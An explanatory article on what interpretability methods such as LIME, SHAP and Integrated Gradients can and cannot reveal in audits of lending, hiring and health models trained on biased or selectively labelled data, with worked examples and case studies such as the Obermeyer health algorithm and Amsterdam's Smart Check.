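# Interpretability Methods in Audits of Models Trained on Biased Data: What They Can and Cannot Show

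## How bias in data reaches a model, and what an audit can ask

Interpretability methods are techniques for finding out what a machine-learning model's decisions depend on, or how the model computes them. Auditors apply them to models that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, medical treatment or bail, because a model trained on limited or biased records can repeat the bias in each new decision. How much an auditor can learn from these methods depends on the kind of bias, how it entered the data and what the auditor wants to establish.

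### From records to decisions

Most models of this kind come from supervised learning. A developer collects past cases, each with a set of inputs (income, postcode, years in work) and a label, which is the outcome somebody recorded for that case (repaid, defaulted). The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its weights. Training compares the formula's outputs with the labels and shifts the weights to shrink the average error, many times over. In symbols, it looks for the function $f$ that minimises

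$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ stands for the inputs of case $i$, $y_i$ for its label, and $\ell$ for a penalty that grows as output and label move apart. The developer then applies the formula to people whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Large language models start out in much the same way, with the next word of a passage in place of the label.

Training error is calculated only from the recorded inputs and labels. If hiring managers marked women down, a model that does the same has a lower average error than one that does not. Because the error is averaged over all cases, a model can also learn a pattern that fits 95% of the people in the data even if it fails for the other 5%.

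### How data can be limited or biased

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical engineers. The first finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. Her data has too few women, so adding pictures of women reduces the problem. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and rarely favours women. He adds data on more women from the same source, but nothing changes because his labels are human ratings, and the new ratings come from the same people and reflect the same prejudice.

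The smile detector suffered from sampling bias, a difference between the people in the data and the people the model will be used on. Data from a smartphone app, for instance, leave out many older and poorer people. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image classifiers, came from the United States and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite work in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Test data can also underrepresent some groups. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so a system could do badly on them and still score well overall.

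The hiring model suffered from label bias, a systematic gap between the outcome recorded in the data and the outcome one cares about. Arrests are used to measure crime, for example, though police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. In a well-known American case, the cost of patients' care was used to measure how much care they needed. Random recording errors tend to average out as data accumulate, but label bias does not. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) notes that nobody, including an auditor, can detect label bias from the data alone, because the data do not contain the outcome one cares about.

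Records of past discrimination are a different case because they may be accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses Amazon's hiring tool, which became public in 2018, as its example of data that accurately reflect an unjust world. Calling such data biased requires a judgement about what the world should look like. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes this judgement in its definition of historical bias, which exists when a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic but in principle should not.

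A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. A CV screener might favour one file format because last year's best hires all came through a recruiter who used it. Poor sampling can produce shortcuts by creating correlations that do not exist outside the dataset.

The harm from missing variables is harder to notice. A lender with no record of rent payments cannot tell a reliable tenant from an unreliable one, so its model will use whatever correlates with reliability, perhaps the postcode.

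Finally, some labels exist only for people whom an earlier decision selected. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if a judge released that defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A common response in credit scoring is to train and test models on approved applicants as though they represented all applicants. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that this can be highly misleading, especially for measures of fairness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise reports that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants misstates both accuracy and fairness for the full pool.

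### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls leaving this attribute out of a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it as ineffective, because other inputs usually carry the same information. Such inputs are called proxies, and postcode is the standard one for race.

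Many weak proxies can together reveal a person's group. Suppose that two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of $n$ inputs, and that the inputs are independent and normally distributed within each group. The best possible guess at a person's group is then right with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 54% with one input, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. A browsing history or a page of free text easily contains that many weak clues.

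Deleting a protected attribute such as sex can make its proxies matter more. If the label is correlated with sex and sex is no longer available, training puts extra weight on other features that are correlated with sex. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect induced discrimination. Deleting the proxies as well is seldom an option, because many of them are also relevant to the decision. Income, for example, differs between men and women, but it also affects whether a person can repay a loan. If an organisation never records the attribute, it is also hard for anyone to check how the groups fare.

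### Outcome gaps

An outcome gap is a difference between groups in decisions or error rates, which an auditor can measure without looking inside the model. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approved loan, $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, and $A$ for the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome:

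$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For $y=1$, this compares true positive rates, the share of good borrowers who get a loan. For $y=0$, it compares false positive rates, the share of future defaulters who get one. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and assume for now that somebody knows how each applicant would behave.

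| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 32 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approved, would default | 8 | 12 |
| Approval rate | 56% | 44% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |

The lender meets equalised odds exactly but misses demographic parity by 12 percentage points. It could close that gap by approving 12 more people in group b. But even if it chose perfectly, approving the eight good borrowers it had refused and then four defaulters, equalised odds would fail, because group b's true positive rate would rise to 100% and its false positive rate to 27%.

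Hardt and colleagues argue against demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates, and because it allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other as long as it approves the same percentage of each. But their argument relies on the label. If the lender's staff recorded late payments as defaults more readily in group b, the 80% and 20% measure agreement with a distorted record. Demographic parity doesn't use the label, so it avoids this problem.

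A real lender would not have the whole table either, because it would know the outcomes of only the 56 and the 44 applicants it approved. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal-opportunity gap is always zero when computed on approved people alone. In the table, both true positive rates become 100% (48 out of 48 and 32 out of 32), however the lender treated everybody else. Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions helps only as far as the predictions are accurate, because errors among refused applicants affect the measured gap, and they affect it more in a group with more refusals.

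Sample size also limits what an audit can show. With 100 applicants per group, a model that favoured neither group would still produce a gap in approval rates of 12 percentage points or more by chance about nine times in a hundred. Audits that split people by race, sex and age at once often have much smaller groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size.

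### Audits and access

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific system against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. Engineers who test their own model are not auditing it, though a separate team in the same company may be. An auditor first finds out what harm to look for and which standard to apply, then takes measurements, and then has to present the results to people who can act on them.

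Terms for auditors are used inconsistently. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor "external" if it has no contract with the company, while Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use "external" for an outsider the company hired and "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others it did not hire. The plain terms "staff", "hired auditors" and "outsiders" are safer. All three groups have found real faults. After Twitter published its image-cropping algorithm and invited the public to look for bias, outside researchers and the company's own team both confirmed that it favoured white faces, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts. A weak audit can also do harm by lending credibility to a bad system, which *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) discusses as "audit washing".

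The tests an auditor can run depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe various levels of grey-box access between the two. They treat access to training data, documentation and source code as a separate kind, called "outside-the-box" access. An auditor with full white-box access may therefore never have seen the data the model was trained on.

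Looking inside a model adds little when an audit measures outcome gaps, because a gap is a difference between average outputs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found in experiments on small classifiers that the number of times an auditor queries the model matters more than seeing its internals.

### Four questions

Suppose an auditor finds the lender's figures of 56% and 44%. The auditor can then determine whether results differ between groups by counting outcomes and applying careful statistics, without needing to explain the model.

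Interpretability methods address a separate question, which is what features a model relies on. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature changes its output. Suppose one lender scores people on income and another on postcode, and both produce exactly the table above. Any test that uses only decisions, outcomes and group membership must give the same result for both. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this and present it as a limit on their own measure. Equal outcomes can also mislead. Ferrara points out that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel in the totals while individuals still face different rules.

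The auditor may next ask where in the data the reliance came from. Heavy weight on postcode is a useful lead, but it looks the same whether people in some postcodes default more often or the lender merely recorded their defaults more diligently. To tell which, the auditor needs the training data and some knowledge of how it was collected.

Whether a model's reliance on a feature is justified depends on the purpose of the decision, the alternatives, and ethical and legal standards. An explanation can establish that postcode drove a refusal, but people have to argue about whether it should have.

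### Explanations and their faithfulness

Some models need no separate explanation. If a lender adds two points for a steady job, subtracts three for a recent default and approves anyone above a cutoff, an auditor can read the rule and work through any case by hand. Most modern models have far too many weights to read this way. For these, auditors use post hoc explanations, produced by a separate procedure after training. Some of these explanations describe the whole model, and others describe a single decision.

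A post hoc explanation is a claim about the model, and it can be false. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Casper and colleagues quote a closely related principle from the US standards agency NIST, that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. If an explanation gives low income as the reason for a refusal, but the model still refuses however high the auditor sets the income, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible. A decision can also be bad when its explanation is faithful, since a faithful explanation of a prejudiced model describes prejudiced grounds.

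The methods fall into six families. Feature attribution gives each input a score meant to measure how much it contributed to an output. A counterfactual test compares a model's decisions on two inputs that differ in one chosen respect, such as the name on a CV. Shortcut discovery methods search for patterns that nobody thought to test. Researchers with white-box access to a language model can use tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders to look for traces of race or gender in its activations. Auditors can also read a language model's stated reasoning, which is the text it generates to explain how it reached its answer. Finally, developers can build a model that people can read directly, like the lender's points system.

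## Faults in the data that no explanation of the model can show

A lender's records show 20 defaults among 100 borrowers in one postcode and 10 among 100 in another. The lower figure may be accurate, or staff may have let 10 more borrowers there catch up on missed payments without recording the defaults. The records are the same in both cases, so the model trained on them and the explanations of its scores are too.

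### Two worlds, one model

This holds for every interpretability method. Somebody records part of the world $W$ as a dataset $D$, training turns $D$ into a model $f$, and an interpretability method turns $f$, sometimes with the help of $D$, into an explanation $E$:

$$W \rightarrow D \rightarrow f \rightarrow E$$

Information about the world reaches the explanation only through $D$. If two worlds produce the same $D$, training produces the same $f$ (given the same random choices along the way) and the method produces the same $E$. An auditor who has only $E$ therefore cannot tell which world it came from. White-box access doesn't help, because the weights also come from $D$. Nor does a more faithful method, because it only describes $f$ more accurately. Whether the labels measure the right thing and whether some people are missing from the data depend on how $W$ produced $D$.

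Hardt and colleagues constructed two worlds in which outcome, group and score have exactly the same joint distribution. In the first, repayment depends on an applicant's group, and the most accurate score combines the applicant's financial record with a stand-in for group, such as the languages spoken at home. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between groups, and the most accurate score is wealth itself. Many people would call the first score profiling and the second reasonable. Even an auditor who sees all the features can't tell which case applies unless they know what the columns mean or make assumptions about causes. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) states the general rule that different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution.

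### A model that predicts cost perfectly

Suppose a year of care costs 1,000 per chronic condition in group A and 700 in group B, because patients in B receive less care for the same illness. Nobody's conditions change from year to year, so last year's cost predicts next year's exactly in both groups. Training produces the model $f(x)=x$, where $x$ is last year's cost. A hospital then enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least 3,500 in a programme of extra care.

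| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, group A | Predicted cost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| 4 | 4,000 (enrolled) | 2,800 |
| 5 | 5,000 (enrolled) | 3,500 (enrolled) |

A patient in group A qualifies with four conditions, while a patient in group B needs five. A faithful explanation shows past cost as the only reason for either decision. Changing the group on a patient's record does not change the decision, because the model does not use it. An auditor with white-box access finds a single weight, equal to 1. The predictions are also perfect in both groups, so there is no gap in prediction errors.

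Suppose instead that conditions in group B are milder, and each needs only 700 of care. The records, the model and its explanations stay the same, but the hospital treats people with equal needs equally. An auditor can't tell the two cases apart even by counting conditions, because the counts are the same in both. Telling them apart requires knowing how ill the patients are, which billing records don't contain.

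### The American health algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports this fault in a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million people a year. At the hospital studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were put forward automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider patients who scored above the 55th. The inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The label was total medical spending in the following year.

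The team obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 and linked them to claims and health records. It then checked calibration, which here means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

where $R$ is the score and $Y$ the outcome. With spending as the outcome, the model roughly passed. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost 35,541 dollars and White patients 34,059.

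The score failed when the outcome was health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often people see a doctor, so the team also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, so it is hard to argue that their conditions were simply milder. The gap arose because spending on Black patients was 1,801 dollars a year lower than spending on White patients with the same number of conditions.

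To estimate the effect on enrolment, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The rise to 46.5% came from swaps based on patients' actual health, which a model would have to predict. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) aptly describes the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing", but presents that rise as the effect of replacing the label. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on different labels, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for the model trained on total cost, 21.0% for avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. Each model also predicted the other two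 outcomes reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning that the choice of label mattered so much.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the fault. Using a label that combined health with cost reduced Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at a given score by 84%. To find and reduce the fault, the team needed to know what the label was and to have health data from outside the model, but it didn't need to explain any individual score.

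### People missing from the data

An explanation describes how a model uses a person's inputs, not whether the result is right for that person. *Toward equitable digital health* (2026) gives the example of a model that may perform poorly for rural patients because it was trained mainly on data from large city hospitals. Suppose such a model treats few clinic visits as a sign of good health. That may be correct in the city, but people in a village two hours from the nearest clinic may make few visits because of the distance. A faithful explanation of a low risk score would be "few visits" in both places. If the data contain no rural patients, they can't show whether the rule works in the countryside either.

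Good test results are weak evidence that a model works for people left out of the training data if the test data leave them out too. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that differences between populations can look harmless among labelled cases even when the model performs much worse for subgroups whose labels are systematically missing.

Explanations can mislead even about the people who are in the data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that popular methods systematically assign importance to inputs that are statistically independent of the outcome. A high score for an input is therefore not enough to show an auditor that the input was related to the outcome in the training data.

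### Outcomes known only for people already selected

Suppose a lender accepts 30 of every 100 applicants, and 12 of those 30 default. Lending to all 100 would have produced a default rate of 12% if the other 70 all repaid, or 82% if none did. The lender's records, its model and the model's explanations are the same in either case.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) could compare accepted borrowers with applicants in general because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo had accepted in the usual way, 39% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

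The researchers also ran a simulation in which they knew every applicant's outcome. They trained one model on accepted applicants and another on all applicants, then summarised each with a surrogate, a simple linear formula fitted to the model's scores. Each surrogate described its own model, and only the differences between their coefficients showed how much training on accepted applicants alone had changed the model. A real lender can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the model trained on all applicants. Testing on accepted applicants didn't reveal the problem either, because it put the default rate among approved loans at about 1.4%, when the true figure for new applicants was about 21%.

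Retraining can make the problem worse, because each model's predictions affect whose outcomes are in the next model's training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which training only on accepted people leads to models arbitrarily far from the correct stable solution.

Statistical methods can narrow the range of possible answers, but they need assumptions. When decision makers such as judges see things that nobody records, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of answers. To reach a single answer, it assumes that the recorded inputs account for the judge's choices apart from chance, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. An explanation of the model cannot confirm the first assumption, because it cannot show whether the judge saw anything else.

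### What an explanation can prompt

A reader who sees past spending ranked first in an explanation may well ask why a model meant to find sick people relies on it. Such questions are useful. Doctors who examined a pneumonia model, for example, noticed that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. But the suspicion comes from what the reader already knows about hospitals, and a reader who didn't know that some patients receive less care would see nothing odd in the explanation.

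A list of inputs is also weak evidence of which label a model was trained to predict. A model trained to predict chronic conditions from the same insurance claims would probably rely on past spending too, since sicker people generally cost more. Asking the developer what the model predicts is quicker than inferring it from the inputs.

Explanations are more useful for judging how much unfairness biased labels could cause. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) added label bias to several datasets and found that it caused the most unfairness where other inputs were good proxies for the protected attribute. In two datasets with weak proxies, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference. An auditor who finds that a model relies on strong proxies therefore has good reason to check the training labels.

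Inferring a bad label from a model's behaviour is less safe than the reverse. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that a model can score an application differently when only the applicant's gender changes, even if the labels are unbiased. This can happen when the data leave out a relevant factor that is more common among women, such as public service, and features that vary with gender act as proxies for the missing factor. According to the paper, label bias and missing variables often look the same in practice.

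Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, shows how much an auditor can learn from a readable model. The city wrote in the Dutch algorithm register that the model made "transparent and explainable" which data had led to a flag. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025), by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the model used 15 inputs, none of them explicitly gender or ethnicity, and its designers knew that some might be proxies. Its labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that they were open to interpretation.

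Investigators found the bias when they re-examined the applications that the model had flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. The city reweighted the training data, which removed much of the gap, and ran a live pilot in 2023. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city shelved the model that November. Lighthouse Reports had the city's code and documentation but could not fully explain the reversal.

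### Evidence that can settle the question

Documentation is the easiest place to start. An auditor can learn from it who recorded the labels, for what purpose, and who never entered the data. In Amsterdam, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label, because it reliably measures how much care people use. Reviewers have to compare the label with the purpose of the model, preferably before training. Documentation can show that a label is a poor match for that purpose, but usually not how much harm it does.

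To find such faults, auditors need a better measure of the outcome. If the dataset already contains one, they may not need many cases. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returned to the health cost problem and compared the three candidate labels on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. If the dataset has no better measure, someone has to measure the outcome again. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) tested speech recognition systems in India and found a difference in accuracy between urban and rural speakers. The difference disappeared after they carefully corrected the transcripts used as labels. An auditor who trusted the original transcripts would have wrongly attributed the difference to the systems, when it came from errors in the test data.

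When outcomes exist only for selected people, the most direct remedy is to select some at random. The IRS, the US tax authority, chooses a small share of its audits this way. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although the agency does not collect data on race. The study used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate different selection rules for people claiming a tax credit for low earners. A rule targeting overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while one targeting all underreported tax selected them less often. Both targets can be measured accurately, so choosing between them is a policy decision.

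Random selection costs money, as Monedo's 66% shows, and in some settings it would be unacceptable. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered, because doctors withdrew life support or they died of another complication. If developers label all these patients as not recovering, a model largely learns to predict when doctors withdrew life support. Shen and colleagues instead used estimates from three to five experts per patient. Models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes gave substantially different chances of recovery for the patients with unknown outcomes. Making their own model agree more with the experts generally made it less accurate on the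 known cases, and the experts' estimates may be wrong.

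## Feature attribution: scoring the inputs behind a decision

No explanation can settle whether a model's labels are right, but one may show which inputs the model relies on. The most common tool is feature attribution, which scores each input to a decision. A refused applicant might get a score of −0.30 for a recent default and +0.10 for a steady job. Auditors tend to treat a large score on race, or on a proxy such as postcode, as a sign of bias, but whether it is one depends on how the method calculates its scores and what the auditors want to know.

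### How the methods calculate scores

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the model with a simple formula that only has to be accurate near one case. To explain a refusal, it makes thousands of altered copies of the application, sends them to the model and records the outputs. It then fits a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, and gives more importance to copies that resemble the original. The weights in that sum are the scores. Papanikou and colleagues write the objective as

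$$\arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $g$ is the simple model, $L$ is its error in imitating the original model $f$, $\pi_x$ gives the importance of each copy according to its closeness to the applicant $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. LIME draws its copies at random, so a second run can give somewhat different scores.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. SHAP starts with no inputs known, reveals them one at a time and records how far the expected output moves at each step. Because the order affects the result, it averages over all possible orders. For a model with a set $N$ of $p$ inputs, the score of input $j$ is

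$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a set of inputs already revealed, $v(S)$ is the expected output when only those inputs are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so practical versions estimate the sum. KernelSHAP, a popular version, solves a weighted regression over subsets to do this, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes.

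Integrated Gradients works on models that have gradients, such as neural networks. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. The user picks a baseline $x'$, often an input with every value at zero or an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real case, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance that the input travelled:

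$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The factor in front of the integral is zero when an input has the same value in the real case as in the baseline, so that input's score is zero however the model uses it. In a bias audit with a baseline of all zeros and a column that records women as 0 and men as 1, every woman gets a score of zero for sex.

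LIME and KernelSHAP need only black-box access, though they require many queries to the model. Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradients, so in practice it requires white-box access.

### Two ways to treat an absent input

SHAP needs the model's expected output when some inputs are unknown, but a model can't run with blanks. The software has to fill them in. The interventional version takes values for the unknown inputs from other people's records and ignores any connection with the known ones:

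$$v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where $x_S$ are the applicant's own values for the known inputs and $X_{\bar S}$ are random people's values for the rest. The conditional version draws only on people who share the applicant's known values:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The choice can decide whether a protected attribute gets a score at all. Suppose that group and district are each 0 or 1 with equal frequency and match for 90% of people. The model approves an applicant exactly when district is 1 and doesn't use group. For a person with both equal to 1, the expected outputs are:

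| Inputs known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| District only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the second row. Under the conditional version, learning that someone belongs to group 1 raises the expected output to 0.9, because 90% of that group live in district 1. With two inputs there are two orders, so each score is the average of two steps:

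$$\text{Interventional: } \phi_{\text{district}} = \tfrac12(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, \quad \phi_{\text{group}} = \tfrac12(0 + 0) = 0$$

$$\text{Conditional: } \phi_{\text{district}} = \tfrac12(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3, \quad \phi_{\text{group}} = \tfrac12(0.4 + 0) = 0.2$$

Researchers disagree about which version is correct. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version because dropping an input from a calculation is an intervention on the model rather than an observation about people. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses an example with the same structure as the district model and calls the conditional scores misleading because they credit an input that the model ignores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a "debate" over indirect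 influence, in which one side wants a score for any input that carries information about the inputs the model uses, even one the model ignores.

The interventional score better suits an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses, because a conditional score of 0.2 for group doesn't show that the model uses group. But an auditor who looks only at the interventional score for group will see zero and may clear a model that sorts people by a close proxy. To notice the problem, the auditor has to see the score for district and also know that district and group nearly coincide.

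Both versions also have practical drawbacks. The conditional version needs a model of how all the inputs relate to each other, which is hard to build when there are many. The interventional version creates unrealistic applicants. In the example, it pairs group 1 with district 0 half the time, although only 10% of group 1 live there. A developer can exploit this by building a model that detects unrealistic applicants and scores them fairly while scoring real ones unfairly. The model's LIME and SHAP explanations will then look harmless.

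### Why neither version measures the outcome gap

The district model approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, an outcome gap of 80 percentage points. None of the four scores is 0.8, and none needs to be, because each score compares one person's output with an average, while the outcome gap is the difference between two groups' averages.

The interventional scores don't change with the size of the gap. The gap would be zero if group and district matched half the time and 100 points if they always matched. In both cases, a person with both values equal to 1 would get 0.5 for district and 0 for group, because the model is the same.

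The reverse can also happen. In the same population, a model could start each applicant at a 50% chance of approval, add 20 percentage points for group 1 and subtract 20 for group 0, then subtract 25 for district 1 and add 25 for district 0. Both groups would average exactly 50%, but the interventional score for group would be 0.2 for everyone in group 1 and −0.2 for everyone in group 0, correctly showing that the model uses group membership.

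An auditor can recover the gap by adding up each person's scores, averaging the totals within each group and subtracting one average from the other. In the original district model this gives 0.8, or 80 points, under either version of SHAP. But each person's total is just that person's output minus the overall average, so the auditor could compute the same gap directly from the decisions. The scores add information by dividing the gap among the inputs, an idea that Ferrara traces through earlier work on fairness. This division depends on the version. Interventional SHAP assigns all 80 points to district, while conditional SHAP assigns 40 to district and 40 to group.

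### When methods disagree

Other methods give different numbers for the same person, all calculated correctly, because they measure different things. If LIME varies group and district independently, its formula reproduces the district model exactly, with a weight of 1 on district and 0 on group. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros also gives district 1 and group 0, if the model's formula is $f = \text{district}$. With a baseline of ones, it gives both inputs 0.

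Krishna and colleagues found in a 2024 study that LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients often give conflicting results on real datasets, as summarised in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. A rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

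*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between attribution methods to two causes: the methods divide credit differently among inputs that act in combination, and they treat correlated inputs differently. Before an auditor concludes that one explanation is wrong, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, split the inputs in the same way, and use the same baseline and treatment of absent inputs. It also recommends checking that each method has enough samples for its estimates to settle. A disagreement is informative only if it remains after these checks. People who receive a finished explanation usually can't run them, so, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* warns, they cannot tell a meaningful difference from an artefact.

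### A theorem about guessing

Even a single, correctly calculated attribution may say nothing about how a model responds to a change in the applicant's data. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every method that meets two conditions. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output for the person and the average output over a baseline population $\mu$:

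$$\sum_{j} \phi_j = f(x) - E_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the score of input $j$ depends only on $f_j$. Interventional SHAP is both complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients for sufficiently smooth models. Developers often cite completeness as a reason to trust these methods.

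The theorem treats the reading of an attribution as a statistical test. Suppose an applicant has savings of 5,000, and an auditor wants to know whether the model's output would change if savings moved by up to 1,000 in either direction. One hypothesis is that the output stays flat over this range, and the other is that it rises in some particular way. The auditor sees only the attribution and may apply any rule to it, including one that involves tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is the probability that it correctly accepts a flat model, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly detects a rising one. Both figures are for the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

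$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the attribution achieves 0.5 and 0.5, which already reaches this limit.

The reason is easiest to see in a model that uses only savings. By completeness, the score for savings must equal the applicant's output minus the average output. Suppose two models both give 0.6 to an applicant with 5,000 in savings, and both average 0.6 over the whole population. One is flat between 4,000 and 6,000, while the other climbs steeply around 5,000. Savings gets a score of zero in both. If the flat model is then changed only for people with more than 50,000 in savings, so that its average drops to 0.5, the score for this applicant becomes 0.1, although the model's outputs near 5,000 are the same. Changing a model far from the applicant can therefore give savings any score while the model's behaviour near the applicant stays fixed.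 Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

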